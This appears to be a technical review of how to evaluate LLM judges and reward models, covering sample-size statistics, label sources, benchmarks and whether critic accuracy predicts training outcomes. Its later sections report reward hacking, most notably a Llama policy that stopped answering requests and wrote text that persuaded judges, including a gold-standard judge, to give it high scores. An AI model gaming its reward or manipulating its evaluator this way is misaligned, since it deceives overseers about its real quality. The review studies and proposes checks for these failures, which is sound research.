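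The stronger argument for retraining is that judges trained on newer responses did better on newer responses in all nine comparisons, by 4.1 points on average. The gain was 0.3 to 2.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0 to 7.6 points when training included DPO.

Retraining the judge slightly reduced its performance on older responses, by an average of 1.1 points. The changes ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. A retrained judge can therefore usually replace the old one, even where older models are still in use.

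The researchers tested the judges on unseen questions and on new responses to training questions. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 4.9 points on average and by about ten in the worst case. Untrained judges scored almost the same on both sets, so the gap comes from training. The judges had probably learned the answers to some of the training questions. A developer who tests only on new responses to training questions will therefore overestimate the judge's accuracy on unseen ones.

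The results on MMLU-Pro follow the same pattern with smaller differences. Judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer responses and 1.2 to 4.5 on unseen questions. The study has only one training run per judge, and each score has a standard error of about one point, so the averages are more reliable than any single comparison.

Singh and colleagues also tried training the old DPO judges for one more pass on newer responses, which takes less compute than retraining from scratch. They conclude that this removes most of the advantage of retraining, but their raw scores on newer responses don't support that.

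| Judge | Old judge | Updated | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Retraining was still about four points better for every judge. The near-zero values the paper cites are the differences between the updated and old judges, so they show that the update achieved very little for two of the three.

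### How many cases a comparison needs

If a judge is right on a share p of n independent cases, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For 500 pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the interval is ±3.8 points. Halving it takes four times as many pairs.

This formula fails for small samples and extreme results. A judge that is right on 20 out of 20 cases would get an interval of zero width. Franzone and colleagues use the Wilson interval instead, which with z = 1.96 runs between

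[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 20 out of 20, it gives 84% to 100%.

Comparing two checkpoints can take thousands of cases. If accuracy rises from 74% to 76% and each checkpoint judges its own independent sample, the gain becomes statistically significant at about 3,600 cases per checkpoint.

It is much more efficient to give both checkpoints the same cases. Cases that both get right or both get wrong then cancel out, and only those where one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. If these make up 10% of the total, the number needed is

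n = 1.96² × (0.10 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 960.

The new checkpoint would be right on about 58 of the 96 cases where the two differ, and the old one on the other 38. McNemar's test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split this uneven. Franzone and colleagues use an exact version, which is slightly stricter for samples of this size.

Both figures are the sample sizes at which an observed gain of two points just reaches significance. If the true gain is two points, the observed gain will be smaller about half the time. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the developer needs roughly twice as many cases.

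These formulas also assume independent cases. The 156 legal test pairs come from about ten questions, and a critic that misunderstands one legal rule may get many pairs wrong. With m pairs per question and a correlation ρ between the results of two pairs from the same question, n pairs carry as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. If m is 16 and ρ is 0.1, the 156 pairs are equivalent to about 62 independent ones, and the interval should be 1.6 times as wide. Adding new questions would therefore improve this test set more than adding pairs to the old ones.

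### Why the best checkpoint's score is too high

Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints that all have a true accuracy of 75% and tests each on 500 pairs. Some will score above 75% by luck, and the developer will pick the one with the highest score. If each checkpoint had its own sample, the best of the ten would score about 78% on average.

The inflation is smaller when all ten checkpoints judge the same 500 pairs, because they share some of the luck. If any two checkpoints differ in correctness on 10% of the pairs, the luck specific to each checkpoint has a standard deviation of √(0.05/500), or one point. The best of ten will score about 1.5 points above the group's average even if none is actually better than the others. Picking the top checkpoint is still reasonable, but the developer should report its score on the final test set, not the score used to pick it.

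Franzone and colleagues compared eleven combinations of DPO settings on the 373 test pairs they later used for their final results. The scores ranged from 69.4% to 73.7%, and the best was 2.2 points above the average. If two combinations typically differ in correctness on 10% of the pairs, the best would score about 1.8 points above the average by chance alone. The effect on their final results is probably small, because they kept only the winning settings and did a new training run on different data. They could have avoided the problem by choosing the settings on a separate development set.

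### Why seed spread is not test-set uncertainty

The 373 pairs come from ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark for answers based on retrieved text. Franzone and colleagues score each response by its log-probability under the trained model, so their results are ranking accuracies. Their best critic, trained from Ministral-8B, ranked 72.7% of the pairs correctly, with a Wilson interval of 67.9% to 76.9%. The untrained model scored 56.8%, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

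They then repeated the training with two other random seeds, got 71.6% and 71.9%, and reported the result as 72.0 ± 0.6. A reader could easily take this to mean that the critic's accuracy on new cases is known to within about half a point.

But the 0.6-point spread measures only how much the randomness of training changes the score on these particular pairs. The three critics got 271, 267 and 268 of the same 373 pairs right. If those pairs happen to be unusually easy, all three scores are too high, and you can't tell that from the spread. The standard error from the choice of test pairs is 2.3 points, about four times the seed spread, and reducing it takes more test cases rather than more seeds.

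The spread across seeds measures how much a training method's results vary from run to run. To show that one method is better than another, a developer needs to train each with several seeds and test on enough cases.

Accuracy by category is even less certain, because each category has fewer cases. The same critic scored 96% on question-answering pairs that test conciseness and 50% on those that test completeness. With about 50 pairs in each category, the interval around the 50% is ±14 points. The gap is still far larger than chance would explain, and the overall accuracy of 72.7% does not show it.

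### Where the labels come from

For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, a program can check each response against a known answer. This is objective and takes few resources, but it only works for tasks with known answers, and it accepts correct answers reached by bad reasoning. It can also skew the test set's difficulty. In the shelf-life study, a question yielded a pair only if the same model answered it both correctly and incorrectly. This excluded 35% to 64% of the DeepScaleR questions, depending on the model. Strong models mostly lost very easy questions, and weak models mostly lost very hard ones.

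When errors are planted, like the bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT, the developer knows exactly what is wrong and where. But planted errors may differ from the errors models make on their own, and the supposedly correct version may contain an error nobody noticed. Franzone and colleagues at first avoided planting errors and used mistakes that four models made naturally. Their later rewriting brought the problem back, because Ministral was told to write some of the bad answers.

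Another language model can label almost any task cheaply, and Franzone and colleagues got their legal labels this way. But the labeling model and the critic may make the same mistakes, and the critic's mistakes would then be counted as correct. When three other models relabeled the answers, 94.9% of the test preferences stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that agreement among models does not replace checking by legal experts. Agreement was also lowest on whether the passages support an answer, which is what the critic is supposed to judge. After correction for chance, it was 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

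Experts are the remaining option for labeling work that has no known answer, such as a research plan, but they are expensive and often disagree. A developer who can afford only a few expert labels can make good use of them by checking a random sample of the cheap labels. This gives an estimate of the share of cheap labels that are wrong, which the developer needs to interpret the judge's accuracy.

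### TASTE and what 92 pairs can show

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of three proposals, first working alone, then discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores.

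Before discussion, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not fix this low agreement, but agreement was 68% among revised judgments that the researcher made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only those judgments, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals, and they estimate that experts agree with these labels 77% of the time. The filters make the labels more reliable but remove the close calls that a judge would often face in practice.

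In 17% of their disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, which a discussion can fix. More often, they expected different experimental results (23%) or weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently (21%). A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objects that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. The published schedule confirms the ten minutes, so the labels are fairly quick opinions.

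The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%. On 92 independent pairs, a judge that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so this result is at the edge of what guessing usually produces. If 19 judges all guessed independently, the highest score would be about 60% on average.

This calculation is too harsh in one way, because the researchers averaged each model's results over two prompts and both presentation orders, which removes some noise. It is also too lenient in treating the pairs as independent, since some proposals appear in as many as ten of them. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning effort is some evidence of real skill. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it compared proposals and from 46% to 58% when it scored them one at a time, although both tests used the same pairs.

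The gap between Fable 5 and the experts is better supported. The human estimate comes from only 85 pairs, so its interval is about ±9 points, but the 17-point difference is still about 2.5 standard errors. The test can't reliably rank the models, however. If two models differ in correctness on 28 of the 92 pairs, one has to be right on at least 20 of those, a lead of 13 points, for the difference to be significant.

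The weakest model scored about 41%, which is within the range of chance on 92 pairs, so the result doesn't show that reversing the model's verdicts would help. A poor result on TASTE also doesn't mean a model is poor at every research skill. In TasteVal, which measures how efficiently models use computation when they design experiments, the best model did better than the best human expert.

A developer would need about 200 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of telling a judge with a true accuracy of 60% from one that guesses. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of research judgment, contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals, enough to measure an accuracy near 50% to within three percentage points. It reconstructs the proposals from papers submitted to the ICLR conference and takes the labels from the reviewers' scores for soundness. However, the reviewers had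 read the full papers, so a judge that sees only the proposal may lack information that determined the label.

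## Whether held-out accuracy predicts usefulness in training other models

A fixed test set suits a critic whose scores don't affect the answers it grades. But training a policy on a critic's scores changes the answers the critic has to grade next, so its accuracy on the old answers may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones.

### How training changes the cases

Suppose a critic ranks ordinary answers perfectly but gives its highest scores to one kind of worthless answer, which the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts. About one held-out pair in 500 will contain such an answer, so the critic's accuracy is at least 99.8%. A test on a few hundred pairs could easily miss the flaw.

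How much the flaw matters depends on how the developer uses the critic. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the critic picks the one it scores highest. When n is 16, 1.6% of the sets contain a worthless answer, and the critic always picks it.

Reinforcement learning can make the problem far worse. If the worthless answers score 5 points above the rest and β is 0.5, the first section's formula for the ideal policy multiplies their odds by exp(5 / 0.5), or about 22,000. Their share of the policy's output then rises from 0.1% to 96%. Real training may stop well before this point, but it pushes the policy in the same direction. The policy earns more reward without getting better at the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking.

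### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) measured how a critic's accuracy changes as the policy learns. They trained an explicit reward model on 50,000 preference pairs and then kept it fixed. The policy wrote pairs of answers, the reward model picked the better answer in each pair, and a DPO update made that answer more likely.

Most of the tasks were synthetic, so the researchers could compute the true reward. In one task, the policy had to use as many of 30 common words as it could in a 50-word text. In another, it had to solve arithmetic expressions step by step. During training, the researchers compared the reward model's choices with the true reward on new pairs from the current policy, leaving out ties. Accuracy fell on most tasks, especially these two, and was at times about 50%, no better than guessing.

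The reward model hadn't changed, so its accuracy on the original held-out pairs would have been the same. One likely reason for the drop is that the policy's outputs no longer resembled the reward model's training data. Another is that the outputs became harder to compare. Once a policy does everything a critic rewards, the remaining differences between two outputs are mostly ones the critic can't detect. Further training with that critic would then improve the policy little, though the critic may still be useful for training a weaker one.

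Discriminator-guided DPO, the method the paper is named after, keeps updating the critic. It started with 1,600 labeled pairs and added 1,000 to 4,000 labels during training, depending on the task. For most tasks, the new labels went to the pairs from the current policy that the critic was least certain about. On the synthetic tasks, the critic's accuracy stayed above chance and in some cases improved, with far fewer labels than the 50,000 used for the fixed model. In a more realistic chat task, where a strong reward model supplied the true labels, updating helped early in training but made less difference overall.

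Singhal and colleagues also tried a separate DPO model as the critic, updated on the same fresh labels. Overall it did about as well as the explicit reward model.

### Whether accuracy predicts the results of training

A developer usually has to choose a critic before training the policy. Three research groups have studied whether a fixed accuracy test helps with that choice.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models from Llama 3 8B by flipping different shares of the training labels. Each model in turn served as the true standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, then used each reward model for best-of-n selection and for training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. To measure the outcome, they divided the gain in true reward from using the imperfect reward model by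 the gain from using the true standard directly.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO. These correlations seem too high to call weak, as the abstract does. But policies trained on critics of similar accuracy often had quite different results, so accuracy was a poor guide to choosing between two good critics.

The correlation also depended on the test cases. Accuracy at telling middling responses from poor ones best predicted the results of best-of-n selection, while accuracy at telling very good responses from middling ones best predicted the results of PPO. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO optimizes the policy further, so the critic must correctly judge better responses than the policy could write at first.

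When they replaced RewardBench's responses with ones from the model they were about to train, the correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n selection, from 0.75 to 0.64. This seems to count against testing a critic on the policy's own outputs, but the responses all came from the model before training. The experiment doesn't show how well a test on the model's later outputs would work, and the D2PO critic failed on those later outputs.

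In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a full RLHF pipeline with several reward models and compared the resulting language models by human votes in Chatbot Arena. Among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

The researchers responded with a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains 16,038 human preferences between answers from 20 leading models. The other has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all from the same model and checked for correctness by a program. This part measures how often the critic's top pick is correct as the number of answers to choose from grows. A good critic should keep improving as it gets more answers. On a set of programming problems, many reward models improved at first but then picked worse answers as the number grew, which ordinary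 pairwise accuracy would not reveal.

The third study, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), tested 113 reward models on its benchmark and in best-of-16 selection on seven tasks, including mathematics, code and factual questions. In most of the benchmark, the critic has to find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25%. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers it selected in the best-of-16 tasks.

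They then used each of 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on similar data reached 60.3. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies at about the level of the DPO version, so a gap of almost 19 points in the critic's score made little difference to the policy.

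Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from a different version of Llama than the policy had, or had been trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the best reward model's training recipe to their own starting model, rather than use that reward model directly.

For each PPO run, they reported the best intermediate checkpoint. This is reasonable if developers can test checkpoints on tasks with known answers, but it hides any later decline caused by reward hacking. A developer who has only the critic's score would not know when to stop training, and differences between critics might matter more in that case.

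### Why the three studies disagree

Separating selection from training makes the findings easier to reconcile. In best-of-n selection, the policy stays the same, so the critic scores roughly the kind of answers a benchmark contains. Both studies that compared the two uses found that accuracy predicted results better for selection than for PPO.

The range of critics tested also matters. Wen and colleagues built theirs to differ in label quality, which makes a correlation easy to find. Frick and colleagues' negative result concerns only the best models, whose accuracies were already so close that other differences between them could easily outweigh accuracy. The flat results in *RewardBench 2* also fit the explanation that accuracy separates bad critics from decent ones but doesn't help rank the decent ones.

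"Accuracy" measures something different on each benchmark. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 75.8 and ArmoRM scores 66.5. On PPE's pairs of correct and incorrect answers, where guessing gives 50%, the Skywork model scores 56% and ArmoRM scores 61%. A developer choosing between the two models would therefore pick a different one depending on the benchmark.

### How an accurate critic can teach slowly

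Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a critic's scores are, and reinforcement learning depends on those distances. Suppose a policy gives two answers with equal probability. One critic scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, the push toward the better answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. That is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the first critic and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for the second, which is one-fiftieth as large.

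*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this using reward variance, the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean, over the outputs the policy is likely to write. In the example, the variance is 0.25 for the first critic and 0.0001 for the second. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the critic's reward.

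A second theorem shows that a critic's accuracy does not determine how quickly a policy learns from it. The theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. A perfectly accurate critic can teach this policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly the same reward to everything the policy is likely to write, while a critic that ranks almost every pair wrongly can teach it quickly by giving one good answer a much higher reward than all the others. A third theorem shows that the critic that works better for one policy may work worse for another, because the two policies write different answers.

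To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and treated the scores of a strong existing reward model as the true rewards. They trained five reward models that differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy. They made a sixth by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale because variance, like the margin, depends on scale. The table shows three of the five trained models, the squeezed one and the true reward.

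| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed rewards | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Models trained with the squeezed model improved much more slowly than those trained with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the imperfect models' advantage disappeared, as the true reward leveled off sooner and in some cases fell.

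After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only about half a dozen reward models, including the one designed to have perfect accuracy but low variance. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy won't always correlate negatively with results.

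Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs rose together, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects. It does show that accuracy measured on responses from outside the policy can mislead. The model trained on no pairs from the policy was the most accurate on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the policy's own outputs. According to the researchers, reward models with this combination worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

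This work makes the strongest case for watching the spread of a critic's rewards, but spread measures how much a critic can move a policy, not whether it moves the policy in the right direction. Spread can be computed without labels, and even a critic that gave random scores could have a high spread. In a further experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward, but the true reward did not rise as much because the model was inaccurate. Spread also matters much less for best-of-n selection, where a perfectly accurate critic is always the best choice, however close together its scores are.

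### Tied rewards

Some training methods compensate for small differences in reward. GRPO, a widely used one, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example with two answers, this would make the two critics' updates equal, but no rescaling can separate answers with identical rewards. The main experiments on reward variance used a different method, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

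*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures such ties in two ways. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a group that get the same reward, averaged over groups. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward, so that GRPO learns nothing from comparing them. If six of eight answers get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the group's tie rate is 54%. The group isn't uniform, so the policy can still learn to avoid the two worst answers, but it can't learn which of the other six is best.

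The researchers trained small Qwen models to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In one version, the judge marked each criterion true or false. In another, it gave a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject.

Accuracy and usefulness moved in opposite directions. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings lowered the judge's accuracy in all four settings but led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. With a weaker 3-billion-parameter judge, ratings raised accuracy in three of four settings but led to better policies in only three of eight comparisons.

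The two accuracies aren't on the same scale, though, because a rating gets partial credit for being close to the reference label, while a true-or-false verdict either matches it or doesn't. The reference labels also came from three other language models, one of which, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the finished policies as well.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of ratings to finer distinctions between answers. Other results in the paper suggest that ties often matter less than this implies. The table shows one policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on medical questions by the 20B judge with three verdict formats. The last two columns give the policy's test scores out of 100.

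| Judge's output | Tie rate | Uniform groups | HealthBench | Held-out medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 26.1 | 32.1 |
| Verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 26.2 | 32.3 |
| Verdict, then critique | 36.2% | 8.4% | 26.1 | 32.5 |

With verdicts alone, the tie rate doubled and more than a third of the groups gave no signal, but the policy scored about the same. The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of a single run, so later training may have differed. More ties did coincide with slightly worse results when the weaker judge had to check all of a scientific answer's criteria at once. Its tie rate for the same policy rose from 26% to 64%, and the policy's two test scores fell by one and two points.

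A high uniformity rate is still worth investigating, because the developer is paying for judgments that have no effect on training. But a low tie rate isn't evidence of skill, because a judge could eliminate ties by adding a random decimal to every score.

### Judges trained to match a gold-standard judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues compared judges that reason in writing before scoring with judges that score immediately. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model that scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They trained the main reasoning judges first on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then with reinforcement learning.

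Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. In the agreement figures below, 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
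| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, both stages | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, both stages | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement did not predict which judges would lead to high gold scores. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking, while a much smaller judge whose agreement was almost four points lower did not appear to. The two 4B judges differed by less than one point in agreement but had opposite results.

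This apparent success for reasoning judges includes a Llama policy, trained with the 4B judge, that had stopped answering the requests. When the researchers read its outputs, they found text designed to persuade a judge to give a high score. This also worked on the gold judge, even after the researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to guard against it.

The policy's manipulation also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared each answer with a baseline model's in the Arena-Hard benchmark. On the creative-writing part, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. In a smaller experiment with judges that compare two answers, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of held-out pairs, but the policy trained with it also learned to manipulate judges.

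A likely explanation is that the smaller judges learned the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a policy that exploited a smaller judge could also exploit the gold judge. This would explain why the reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning led to the more familiar pattern, in which the policy scored well with its own judge but not with the gold one.

The result also limits what the earlier experiments can show. Wen et al. and Razin et al. each used a reward model as the true standard, so their measurements can show where a critic departs from that reward model but not where both are wrong.

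### Held-out reward from the same judge

Developers often report that a policy's reward also rises on held-out prompts. This shows that what the policy learned carries over to new prompts, but a habit of exploiting the judge would carry over too, because the same judge, with the same mistakes, scores the new responses. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge on held-out prompts, while their scores from the gold judge were falling.

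In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer technical questions, with GPT-OSS-20B scoring each answer against a list of criteria and a source passage that Llama couldn't see. The average reward on held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. However, GPT-OSS-20B supplied both the training rewards and these scores, and the researchers also used held-out reward to choose the checkpoint. They acknowledge that the rise does not rule out reward hacking specific to this judge, and they had no human labels or second judge to check it against.

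The policy also improved on all four benchmarks with known answers. Accuracy rose by 0.9 and 2.8 points on two sets of mathematics problems and by 8.7 and 8.1 points on two versions of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The judge did not score these benchmarks, so they are better evidence that the policy learned something useful. But the original model scored about 25% on GPQA, which is what guessing among four options would give, so part of the gain might come from handling the format better. Even if the gain of eight points in science is real, it is little help in judging how much of the 46-point rise in reward was deserved.

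### Fresh labels during training

A developer can check a critic directly by measuring how often it agrees with independent labels on the current policy's outputs. At regular points in training, the developer has the current policy write two answers to each of a set of new prompts and gets labels from a source independent of the critic. About 100 pairs are enough to notice a fall in accuracy from 75% to 50%, but smaller changes require the larger samples discussed in the previous section.

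The developer should choose these pairs at random. D2PO mostly labeled the pairs its critic was least certain about, which is a good way to improve a critic but would make its accuracy look worse than it is. Labels on randomly chosen pairs can be used both to train the critic and to measure its accuracy, as long as the critic judges each pair before training on it.

Pairs from the current policy alone can still miss a serious failure. If every output contains the same trick, the critic may still rank the outputs correctly because they differ only in other ways. The developer should therefore also compare the current policy's answers with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. If the critic favors the new answer in 95% of these pairs but people favor it in only half, the rise in reward reflects something that people don't value, even if the critic's accuracy on the current policy's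 pairs looks normal.

If the critic's accuracy falls but people still clearly prefer the newer answers, training is still working, and the critic may be nearing the limit of how much it can improve the model. Once people stop preferring the newer answers, the developer should stop training or update the critic with the new labels.

Such labels can be cheap. In the D2PO chat experiment, 500 GPT-4 preferences cost $60 per run. But labels from another language model are still risky. Two strong judges gave high scores to the policy that had learned to manipulate them. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the policy's outputs, over 100 of which showed the same pattern.
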